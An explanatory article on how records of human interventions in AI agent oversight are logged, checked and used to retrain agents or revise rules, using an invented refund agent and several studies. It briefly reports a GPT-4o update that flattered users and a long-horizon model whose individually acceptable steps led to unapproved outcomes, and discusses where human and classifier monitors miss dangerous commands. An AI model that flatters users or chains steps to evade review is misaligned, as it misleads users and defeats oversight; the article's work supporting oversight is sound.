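# How records of human interventions are used to retrain AI agents and revise their rules

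## What a human intervention is and what can be changed in response

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or a robot body. A human intervention is any act by which a person supervising an agent changes what it does, such as refusing a proposed action, stopping a run halfway, altering an output or finishing the job themselves. An intervention record is the stored account of the context, the proposed action, what the person did and why, and what followed. Developers use these records to find faults, rewrite the rules an agent works under and, in some cases, retrain the agent, which means any further training that changes its model. Interpreting the records correctly is harder than collecting them because a single intervention usually has several possible causes.

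### One denied refund

Take an invented retailer of kitchen equipment, whose agent handles requests for refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and either pays or refuses. Any refund above £100 waits for a supervisor. The retailer's rules allow 60 days to return a faulty item and 30 days to return one that the customer simply does not want. A customer writes that her coffee machine never gets the coffee properly hot, and asks for the money on her new card. The machine cost £120 and arrived 41 days ago. The agent proposes a full refund. The supervisor presses "deny" and moves on to the next case. (All these figures are invented.)

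At least five explanations fit that record:

- The model erred. The machine works as designed and the customer was merely disappointed, so the 30-day limit applied.
- The written rules are wrong. The agent applied the 60-day limit correctly, but the retailer now sends faulty machines for repair first and nobody updated the text.
- No rule covers the case. The supervisor objected to paying a card other than the one that bought the machine, and the rules contain nothing about that.
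- The software around the model hid a fact. The warehouse had already sent a replacement, and the model never received that information.
- The supervisor was mistaken. He saw "41 days", remembered the 30-day limit and forgot the other one.

The remedies differ, and applying the wrong one does harm. For example, if the supervisor was mistaken, training the model on his denial would teach it to refuse customers who are entitled to their money.

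Studies of real users show a similar mixture. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working through 400 web tasks with an agent. Some participants stepped in because the agent had made an error or got stuck. Others had never stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realized this only when the agent was about to ignore it. Others took over because the agent could not operate the web page. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. But 7% came from users who already had enough help to go on alone, another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. Anthropic had its own model sort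 the reasons, so the shares are approximate, but roughly a fifth of the interruptions may not reflect any fault in the agent.

### The parts of an agent, and two meanings of "policy"

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions. It gives refund approval as an example of work suited to agents, and says a person should check actions such as large refunds until the agent has proved reliable. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its context, tools and memory. In the refund case, it determines whether the model sees the warehouse's note about a replacement.

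The oversight layer consists of the people, classifiers or rules that inspect an agent's actions and can stop or change them. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* divides it into automatic checks and human approvals. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. A developer who relies on these checks can therefore leave a payment in the middle of the chain unchecked.

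"Policy" has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how robots can learn from interventions, writes it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. This learned policy exists only as numbers inside the model and can't be read as text. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, a policy is a developer's list of the tool calls that must wait for a person. That list is part of the written policy, meaning the rules, permissions and instructions, in words or code, that set out what the agent may do. To a robotics researcher, "updating the policy" means changing the model, but to a compliance officer it means editing the written rules. For example, the retailer's 60-day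 limit is part of the written policy, while the agent's tendency to treat lukewarm coffee as a fault is part of the learned policy.

### What each kind of intervention carries

Teegavarapu and colleagues split a supervisor's behaviour into when the person steps in and what the person then does. A denial, which stops one proposed action before it happens, shows only when the person stepped in.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out how much a learner can infer from so little. They treat an intervention as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody spelled out. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. The learner can therefore compare two courses of events, one where the robot stops and one where it continues, and infer that the person probably prefers the first. Applied to a denial, their formula is

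$$P(\text{deny}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\text{stopped})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{stopped})} + e^{\beta r(\text{continued})}}$$

where *r* is the reward, a number for how good each course of events is, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model of a stop.

How much a denial reveals depends heavily on β. As an invented example, suppose a refund is either one unit worse or one unit better than no refund. A careful supervisor with β = 2 denies the bad refund 88% of the time and the good one 12% of the time, so a denial multiplies the odds that the refund was bad by about 7.4. A hurried supervisor with β = 0.5 denies them 62% and 38% of the time, so a denial multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. In both cases, the learner can't tell from the denial what the agent should have done instead.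 A typed reason would help, since Jeon and colleagues count language as a separate source of evidence that narrows down which behaviours are acceptable.

An interruption halts a run, so it also records when the person stepped in. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) models an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments when the run could have ended. Under this model, the person stops the run where it should have ended. This assumes that the person can see the robot's planned path, but people watching an agent often cannot. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good when people stepped in as at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before. This small pilot suggests that people may interrupt well after the step that caused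 the trouble.

In a correction, the person replaces the proposed action with another. If the supervisor had changed the destination of the £120 to the original card and let the payment go through, four of the five explanations would have become unlikely, leaving the missing rule as the most likely one. Jeon and colleagues show that a learner can treat a correction as a comparison in which the corrected action is probably better than the original, though not necessarily the best available. They also point out that the kind of intervention is evidence. A supervisor who could have edited the refund but denied it presumably thought no edit would make it acceptable. This inference is weaker if editing takes much more effort than denying, such as ten clicks instead of one.

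Huq and colleagues define a takeover as an unbroken series of steps with the human in control, and they measure how often the agent gets control back afterwards. Takeovers are attractive as training material because they provide a whole sequence of actions to copy, but those actions may be poor. In the robot study, people's actions during takeovers scored lower than full demonstrations of the task, and lower than the actions the robot chose at the same points after it had finished training. Part of the gap came from differences in method. For example, the robot might have settled on a left-hand grasp where the person used a right-hand one.

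Rollback happens after the agent has acted. It can reverse an action, for instance by recalling a payment, or replace a new version of the agent with the old one. By then the person has seen some of the consequences, whereas a supervisor who denies a refund never finds out what it would have led to. Some actions can't be reversed. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers, and gave the example of an email to a customer.

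A pause suspends the agent, or a whole deployment, while people investigate. It usually responds to a pattern of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, after staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Part of the problem was that the steps in a series could each look acceptable and still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Records of single denials would be of little use for finding such a series.

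### Why a blocked action leaves the model as it was

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn input text into output text. A training program first runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Next comes supervised fine-tuning on what OpenAI calls ideal responses, in an account quoted by Willison (2025) in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The developer then releases the weights as a fixed version, and using the model does not change them. The developer has good reasons not to change them either, because many customers share that version and the developer's tests apply only to the weights it tested.

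When the supervisor denies the refund, software like LangChain sends the model a message that a person rejected the tool call. The agent can use that message for the rest of the conversation, perhaps by offering a repair instead. The next customer's conversation starts with the same weights but without the message, so the agent is as likely as before to propose the same kind of refund unless somebody stores the denial in the scaffold's memory or uses it for training.

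The gap between use and training can be short. *Real-time RL for Composer*, the software company Cursor's account of how it trains its coding model, reports a new version every five hours, built partly from users' reactions. In the robot experiments, training takes place between trials. In both cases the weights are changed by a separate training step, not by the block itself.

### What can be changed

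An organisation that has read its records can respond in six ways, one of which is to change nothing. The speeds below are rough and vary widely between organisations.

| Response | Typical speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the weights | Days to months, hours at the fastest | Everything the model does, including cases nobody examined | The developer can restore the old weights, but only as a whole |
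| Change the scaffold or prompt | Hours to days | Every run that uses them | High, if someone kept the old version |
| Revise an existing rule | Minutes to edit, longer to agree | Every case within its wording | High, though payments already made under it stand |
| Add a new rule | Days, including drafting and checks | The cases it describes, and some it catches by accident | High at first, lower once other rules depend on it |
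| Change the amount of supervision | Minutes for the setting, longer to find staff | The actions people review | Immediate |
| Change nothing | None | None | Later action remains possible |

OpenAI responded to one faulty update at several of these speeds. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who announced that a first fix had gone out overnight. This fix changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI began to restore the earlier model on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then listed slower work, including changes to training and additional guardrails.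 The same employee said that the original system prompt had itself had unintended effects, so quick changes to a prompt are not always safe.

A rule can be written into the refund agent's instructions, where it works only as far as the learned policy leads the agent to follow it, or built into the payment tool as a limit that holds whatever the model proposes. LangChain's software lets a developer pause only those calls whose details meet a condition, so the retailer could have a supervisor review every refund that would go to a different card. OpenAI's guide recommends adding guardrails as new failures appear. It also recommends agents for work where the existing rules have become unwieldy, and a retailer that adds a rule after every denial will eventually have unwieldy rules again.

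Supervision can be increased or reduced. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes and applying stricter approval to financial transactions. Adding more review can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users seem to change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%.

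When an intervention results from a supervisor's slip or a customer's change of mind, the right response is to change nothing. Teams can easily overlook this option when their training pipeline needs data. A single record does not hold enough evidence to choose among the six options.

Suppose the retailer's supervisors deny 40 refunds in March and 10 in June, out of the same number of requests (again, invented figures). The agent may have stopped proposing bad refunds, a new limit in the payment tool may now block them before a supervisor sees them, or the supervisors may have grown tired. Anyone who works with such records therefore has to determine what they show should change, and whether the oversight improves the agent itself or only stops some of its actions.

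## Recording interventions and checking whether they were right

A record that contains only the word "deny" has at least five possible explanations, as the coffee machine refund showed. A fuller record would rule out most of them, but someone has to design it before the denial, because a month later the supervisor is unlikely to remember his reason or what was on his screen. Even a complete record shows only what the person did, so anyone retraining the agent on it also has to check whether the person was right.

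### What a usable record contains

The table shows how a record for the coffee machine might look if the retailer had asked the supervisor for a reason and followed the case to its end. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Customer's messages, order page, warehouse note "no replacement sent", instructions to the model | Telling whether the model ignored a fact or never received it; replaying the run |
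| Proposed action | Refund £120 to card ending 4471; card ending 0926 paid for the order | Seeing what the supervisor objected to |
| Human action | Denied, with no edit | Telling a denial from a correction or an unanswered request |
| Reason | "Not the card that paid. Nothing in the rules about this." | Telling a missing rule from a model error |
| Time | Request appeared 10:14:07, denial 10:14:41 | Spotting hurried decisions |
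| Reviewer | Supervisor 12 | Finding out whose decisions hold up |
| Versions | Model 3.2, scaffold 88, refund rules 14 | Comparing behaviour before and after a change |
| Outcome | Retailer refunded the original card; its workshop found a faulty heater | Checking the decision against events |
| Handback | Yes; the agent then proposed the original card and the supervisor approved | Telling a brief correction from a takeover |
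| Why the retailer kept this run | Intervention (it also keeps a random 2% of runs without one) | Calculating rates; finding what supervisors missed |

This record suggests that a rule is missing. The supervisor objected to the card that would receive the refund, then approved the same refund once it went to the original card. The workshop's finding supports the agent's use of the 60-day limit, and the model had the warehouse's note.

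Recent designs for agent logs include many of these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores the exact details of the proposed action, the verdict of each automatic check, the version of the rules, the approver's identity and the prompt the approver saw. Teams can easily forget to record the prompt. If the screen showed only "Refund £120?", a supervisor who approved it might not have known about the new card. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions and may contain private information, so an investigator has to infer from the action why the model proposed it.

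The record also needs to describe the human's action in detail. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, stores an edit as a list of exact differences, with a reason and tags. In its example, a reviewer changes the amount of a credit in a refund case and records the change as a goodwill adjustment. Without that reason, a training program could treat the agent's original amount as a mistake, although it may have been correct under the rules. The draft also distinguishes between a person declining to decide and nobody answering a request in time, neither of which is evidence that the agent's action was wrong.

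A recorded reason for an intervention is most useful when someone else can check it. In a demonstration record from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a reviewer diagnosing an equipment fault rejects one argument because a cited source excludes the equipment's serial number. Another person can check that reason against the source, which would be impossible if the reviewer had written only "looks wrong".

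The retailer can't tell from denials alone how often the agent acts well, so it also needs a random sample of runs without an intervention. Organisations are most likely to skip this sample, since nothing seems to have happened in those runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people who review only aggregate performance need a record of the system's actions, not just its predictions.

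Storing the full context conflicts with privacy, because a complaint about a coffee machine can contain an address, a card number and details of the customer's health. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping records minimal and giving each reader a different view. Developers can see detailed runs, auditors need versions and overrides, and affected customers should see only the actions that concern them.

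### What European law requires and limits

The EU's AI Act makes parts of such a record compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. A refund agent probably falls outside this class. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee it be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, tests separately whether each of the first three abilities works in the time available. It also counts logging by hand or logging only a sample as a gap. A 2% sample can therefore support a quality check, but it would not replace a complete log.

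Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after release. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining on interventions could create such a feedback loop. For example, supervisors who have grown used to an agent that refuses most refunds might start to deny the few it proposes, and the next version, trained on those denials, would refuse even more.

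These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the similar British rules already limit an organisation's freedom to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A customer who describes a fault to get a refund has not thereby agreed to let the retailer train a model on her message. The retailer can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest as its legal basis instead of consent. If it does rely on consent, that consent must specifically cover training, and the customer can withdraw it. Deleting her record from a dataset is simple, but removing its influence from the model's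 weights may require retraining the model without it.

### What 400 recorded web tasks contain

Huq and colleagues collected CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 web tasks. Each of the 20 participants, all aged between 20 and 30, did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. One set task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The agent, a browser extension running OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each step it proposed. The participant could let the agent continue, pause it or take over. The extension logged each action with the time, a snapshot of the page and whether the agent or the participant took the action.

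Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. This gave them control over their data, but it may have removed some runs that went badly.

The researchers count 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, but their averages of 1.6 human steps per set task and 0.9 per free task imply only about 500 human steps in total. On the larger count, people took 54 steps for every 100 by the agent, while the published intensities are 22% for set tasks and 16% for free ones. Anyone reusing the data should recount the steps first.

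Four measures describe how a user intervenes. Over all of one user's runs, let *H* be the number of human steps, *A* the number of agent steps and *E* the number of intervention events, each an unbroken series of human steps. Frequency divides events by all steps, and intensity divides human steps by agent steps:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{E}{H+A}\qquad \text{intensity}=\frac{H}{A}$$

Position is the average point in the run at which the human steps occur. Handback is the share of events after which the agent acts again:

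$$\text{position}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{s_i}{L_i}\qquad \text{handback}=\frac{R}{E}$$

Here $s_i$ is the position of the *i*-th human step in its run (4 for the fourth step), $L_i$ is the number of steps in that run, and *R* is the number of events after which the agent gets control back.

In an invented run of ten steps, the person acts at steps 4, 5, 9 and 10. These steps form two events, so the frequency is 2/10, or 0.2. The intensity is 4/6, or 0.67. The position is the average of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.7. The agent regains control after step 5 but not after step 10, so the handback rate is 0.5.

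These formulas don't suit every agent. A supervisor who denies a refund and lets the agent try again takes no step himself, so his denial would count as zero events. The retailer would have to count denials separately.

Participants explained their interventions after the task, so their stated reasons rely partly on memory. Huq and colleagues sort these reasons into errors, unmet preferences and pages the agent could not operate. In one error, the agent set a location filter before finishing its search for the product. The last category also includes cases where users took over in advance because they feared a mistake they could not undo.

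The researchers then used k-means, a method that groups similar data points, to divide the users by the four measures. They set the number of groups to four and named each after its typical behaviour. "Takeover" users step in rarely and late, and usually finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users step in often and pass control back and forth. "Collaborative" users make short, early interventions and nearly always return control. "Hands-off" users let the agent run. With 20 people, each group averages five members, so the four styles are better treated as descriptions of these participants than as general types of user.

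### Predicting when people will step in

Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The test set had 251 steps, and users intervened at about 15% of them, so a model that never predicts an intervention is right 85.3% of the time.

| Predictor | Correct steps | Interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0% |
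| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 91.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA 8B before training | 18.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA 8B after training | 81.7% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 74.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained for this task | 68.1% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for this task | 68.1% | 43.2% |

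The reported improvement of "61.4–63.4%" is the percentage-point rise in correct steps for the two models the researchers trained. Both started from a very low level. After training, Gemma only did as well as a rule that never predicts an intervention, although half of the interventions it predicted were real. On a separate timing score, which penalises predictions that come too early, Gemma got 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet got 0.293. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models could do.

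The researchers left the hands-off users out of both training and testing because these users never intervened. The predictor might therefore needlessly interrupt people who are content to let the agent run. The lack of interventions is also ambiguous, since a user who approves of every step produces the same record as one who has stopped watching.

For the user study, the researchers added the predictor to the browser extension so that the agent asked for help only when the model expected an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants back, four of whom returned, and recruited 12 new people. They then compared these 16 people's ratings with the original participants' earlier ratings of the old version. The new ratings were 36.8% higher on average across six questions about topics such as effort and control. This result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the predictor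 caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign users to the two versions and most of the new ratings came from people who had never tried the old one.

CowCorpus also has no label for whether each intervention was needed. A model trained on it will learn when people step in, including when they don't need to.

### Why an intervention is not proof of an error

A person can interrupt a run that would have succeeded anyway. This can't be seen in ordinary records, because the intervention changes what happens next. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by letting each run finish first. A small language model, the student, worked through a problem alone. A teacher, either a larger model or a person, then read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. The student continued from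 that point with the message in its context, so the researchers could compare the results with and without help.

The study used 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, with four models as teachers. The teachers intervened in 90% of runs, on average after only 18% of the reasoning. About a quarter of these interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. The other 69% or so did not change whether the answer was correct.

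In a separate test with 30 brain teasers, people waited longer than the models to intervene. The 25 participants intervened in 74% of runs, typically after three quarters of the reasoning, while the models intervened in 94%, after about a quarter. On six of the puzzles, the student would have found the answer alone, but the models still intervened in 72% of those runs and people in 37%.

Another 25 participants saw the whole run, including the verdict that the answer was correct, before they decided whether to intervene. They still intervened in 40% of the runs that had succeeded, whereas the models, given the same information, never did. A third of these human interventions only praised or confirmed the answer. In others, people pointed out a flawed step that happened to do no harm. An intervention can therefore contain a valid criticism even when it isn't needed to get the right result.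 For example, a supervisor has good reason to object if an agent reads the wrong customer's order, even if it then refunds the right amount.

The experiment is limited as evidence about oversight because the students were simulated and the instructions told participants to help, which probably encouraged them to speak up. A supervisor with a long queue might stay silent instead. The result for people also rests on only six puzzles. Still, people stepped in on more than a third of the runs that would have succeeded without them, so supervisors may sometimes intervene unnecessarily too.

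### How often people are right when they overrule an algorithm

The supervisor may also be wrong. Since before AI agents existed, economists have studied whether people are right when they overrule an algorithm's recommendation.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. They divided this count by the largest number possible among those applicants to get an exception rate, which averaged 22%.

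Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it lacked, their exceptions should have produced better workers. Firms later hired some of the applicants whom managers had first passed over, which provided a partial substitute for the missing comparison. The greens among them stayed roughly 14% longer, and the yellows roughly 12% longer, than the reds whom managers had preferred. The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants had declined an offer. The main finding held when the researchers kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

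Bail decisions raise a harder version of the same problem, because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed a new offence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in a large American city. Judges who receive similar defendants release different shares of them, so outcomes under lenient judges help to estimate what would have happened to people whom strict judges detained. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

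They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, the overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the rest, but fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

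Later work gives mixed evidence on whether people are right to override an algorithm. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who received advice from a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Retraining a system on these departures could teach it the same pattern.

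Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, reached a more favourable result. They studied advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flags students at risk of failing and then chose among 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. The researchers tested whether each kind of help was related to students' later results after accounting for the information an algorithm would have had. If it was, the advisers may have known something extra. Five kinds passed, making up about two thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show this type of expertise, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish it.

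The percentages from courts and hiring offices should not be applied to AI agents. A bail recommendation is a single prediction of a kind that algorithms usually make well. An agent can fail in stranger ways, and its supervisor may have information the agent lacks, such as the existence of a replacement machine. Differences in skill between individuals are more likely to hold for supervisors of agents too. If one supervisor in ten is much better than the rest, training on everyone's denials would mostly teach the agent to copy the other nine.

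### Four ways to check a decision

A second supervisor should review the same context and proposed action without seeing the first supervisor's decision. The sample must include refunds that the first supervisor allowed, or the second will know that every case was a denial.

As an invented example, two supervisors review the same 200 refunds:

| | Second supervisor allows | Second supervisor denies |
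|---|---|---|
| First supervisor allows | 150 | 10 |
| First supervisor denies | 20 | 20 |

They agree on 170 cases, or 85%, which sounds good. But the first supervisor allows 80% of refunds and the second allows 85%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic of agreement, corrects for this:

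$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.71}{1-0.71}\approx 0.48$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.48 is middling. The denials look worse on their own, because the second supervisor upheld only 20 of the first one's 40. With so few denials, the true share that a second supervisor would uphold could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

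Kappa tends to fall when denials are rare, even if the reviewers are just as careful, so the retailer shouldn't compare it between queues with very different denial rates. Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. If both supervisors learned the 30-day limit and never heard of the 60-day one, they will agree perfectly and reject valid claims.

The retailer can check supervisors' decisions against later outcomes by testing the machines that customers send back and recording complaints and disputed payments. This works well for refunds that supervisors allowed, but the outcome is often missing for those they denied, just as it is for detained defendants. If the retailer assigns cases by rota, so that each supervisor receives a similar mix, it can compare strict supervisors with lenient ones much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges. Where a mistaken refund would cost little, it could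 also pay a random 5% of the refunds that supervisors wanted to deny and see how many of those machines were faulty. It should not do this with an action that could injure someone or that nobody can reverse.

A developer can check whether an intervention was needed by replaying the run without it. The developer restores the agent to the moment before the person stepped in, replaces the payment tool with a simulated one and lets the agent continue. This takes several replays because a model can respond differently to the same input. In an invented example, a supervisor interrupts because the agent has opened the wrong order, but the agent notices the mistake by itself in eight of ten replays. The interruption was probably unnecessary for the result, although it may have saved time.

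Replay depends on the record more than any other check does. It needs the full context, the exact versions and every tool's output, and someone has to simulate what the customer would have written next. Replay is also of little use when a person denied the agent's final action. If that action was a payment, the replay will end in the payment, and the developer still has to decide whether the payment was right.

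**Comparing the reason with the facts** takes the least work of any check, and the retailer can do it for every record. If the supervisor typed "over 30 days" and the customer reported a fault, the denial contradicts the written rules. If he gave no reason and decided within two seconds, the record deserves less trust. But a typed reason is not always the real one, and a supervisor who has to type one 80 times a day may settle on a phrase that fits every case.

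A retailer with 40 denials a month can check all of them, but one with 40,000 should check a random sample, plus extra cases involving expensive refunds or supervisors whose colleagues often disagree with them. It should then add each result to the record as "upheld", "overturned" or "undecided". If it deletes the undecided cases, it will train and test the agent only on decisions that were easy to judge.

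## What intervention rates show

The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of actions, turns or tasks in which one could have occurred. If the retailer's supervisors reviewed 1,000 refunds in each month, the rate fell from 4% in March (40 denials) to 1% in June (10 denials). (All figures for the retailer are invented.) To find out whether the agent or its supervisors caused the fall, the retailer has to break the rate into its parts.

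### One rate and three unknowns

Let *f* be the share of proposed refunds that are bad, meaning that the retailer would not want to pay them. Let *s* be the catch rate, the share of bad refunds that the supervisors deny, and let *q* be the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable refunds that they deny by mistake. Out of *N* refunds, *fN* are bad and the supervisors deny *sfN* of them. The other (1 − *f*)*N* are acceptable, and the supervisors deny *q*(1 − *f*)*N* of those. Adding the two groups of denials and dividing by *N* gives the intervention rate *r*:

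$$r = fs + (1-f)q$$

This rearranges to *r* − *q* = *f*(*s* − *q*), so

$$f=\frac{r-q}{s-q}$$

Epidemiologists use the same equation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For intervention rates, the supervisors take the place of the test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the estimator to language models that judge other models' output.

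Suppose a second review finds that 20 of the 40 denials in March were mistakes. That would mean the supervisors wrongly denied about 2% of the acceptable refunds that month. If they had kept making mistakes at that rate, they would have denied about 20 refunds in June even if the agent had proposed no bad ones. They denied only 10, so the supervisors' behavior had almost certainly changed, whether or not the agent's had. Combining March's false-alarm rate with June's intervention rate would make *f* negative, a result that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a measure of prevalence. A negative *f* is still useful as a sign that an old value of *q* no longer applies.

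An intervention rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic check for failed conversations flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human review found 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions, so it would have missed these defects however often they occurred. A language model that graded the conversations had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the developers had not connected those notes to the check.

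### How many dangerous commands people refuse

The catch rate is usually unknown because nobody counts the bad actions that people let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured it by planting bad actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

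The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which software approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

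If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so some of this decline may reflect differences between people who had short sessions and people who had long ones.

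Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify changing it. The commands were planted, and the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. People with nothing of their own at risk may approve commands more readily, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests tire people out but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

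The experiment did not measure how often testers refused harmless commands, and that gap matters a great deal. In ordinary use, Anthropic found, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so the intervention rate is 3%. Combining this with the catch rate of 13.6% gives very different shares of bad actions, depending on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate *q* | Implied share of bad actions *f* |
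|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0% |

For example, with *q* at 2%, *f* is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.136 − 0.02), or about 8.6%. Raising *q* to 2.9% adds only nine mistaken refusals per thousand acceptable requests but cuts the estimate by almost nine tenths. These figures illustrate the formula and do not estimate how often Claude Code proposes something dangerous, because the two rates come from different people in different settings. Users also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger.

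The estimate is so sensitive because people in the experiment stopped few bad actions, so *s* and *q* are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference between them is small. With a catch rate of 89%, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.9% would lower the estimate by only one percentage point, from 1.1% to 0.1%.

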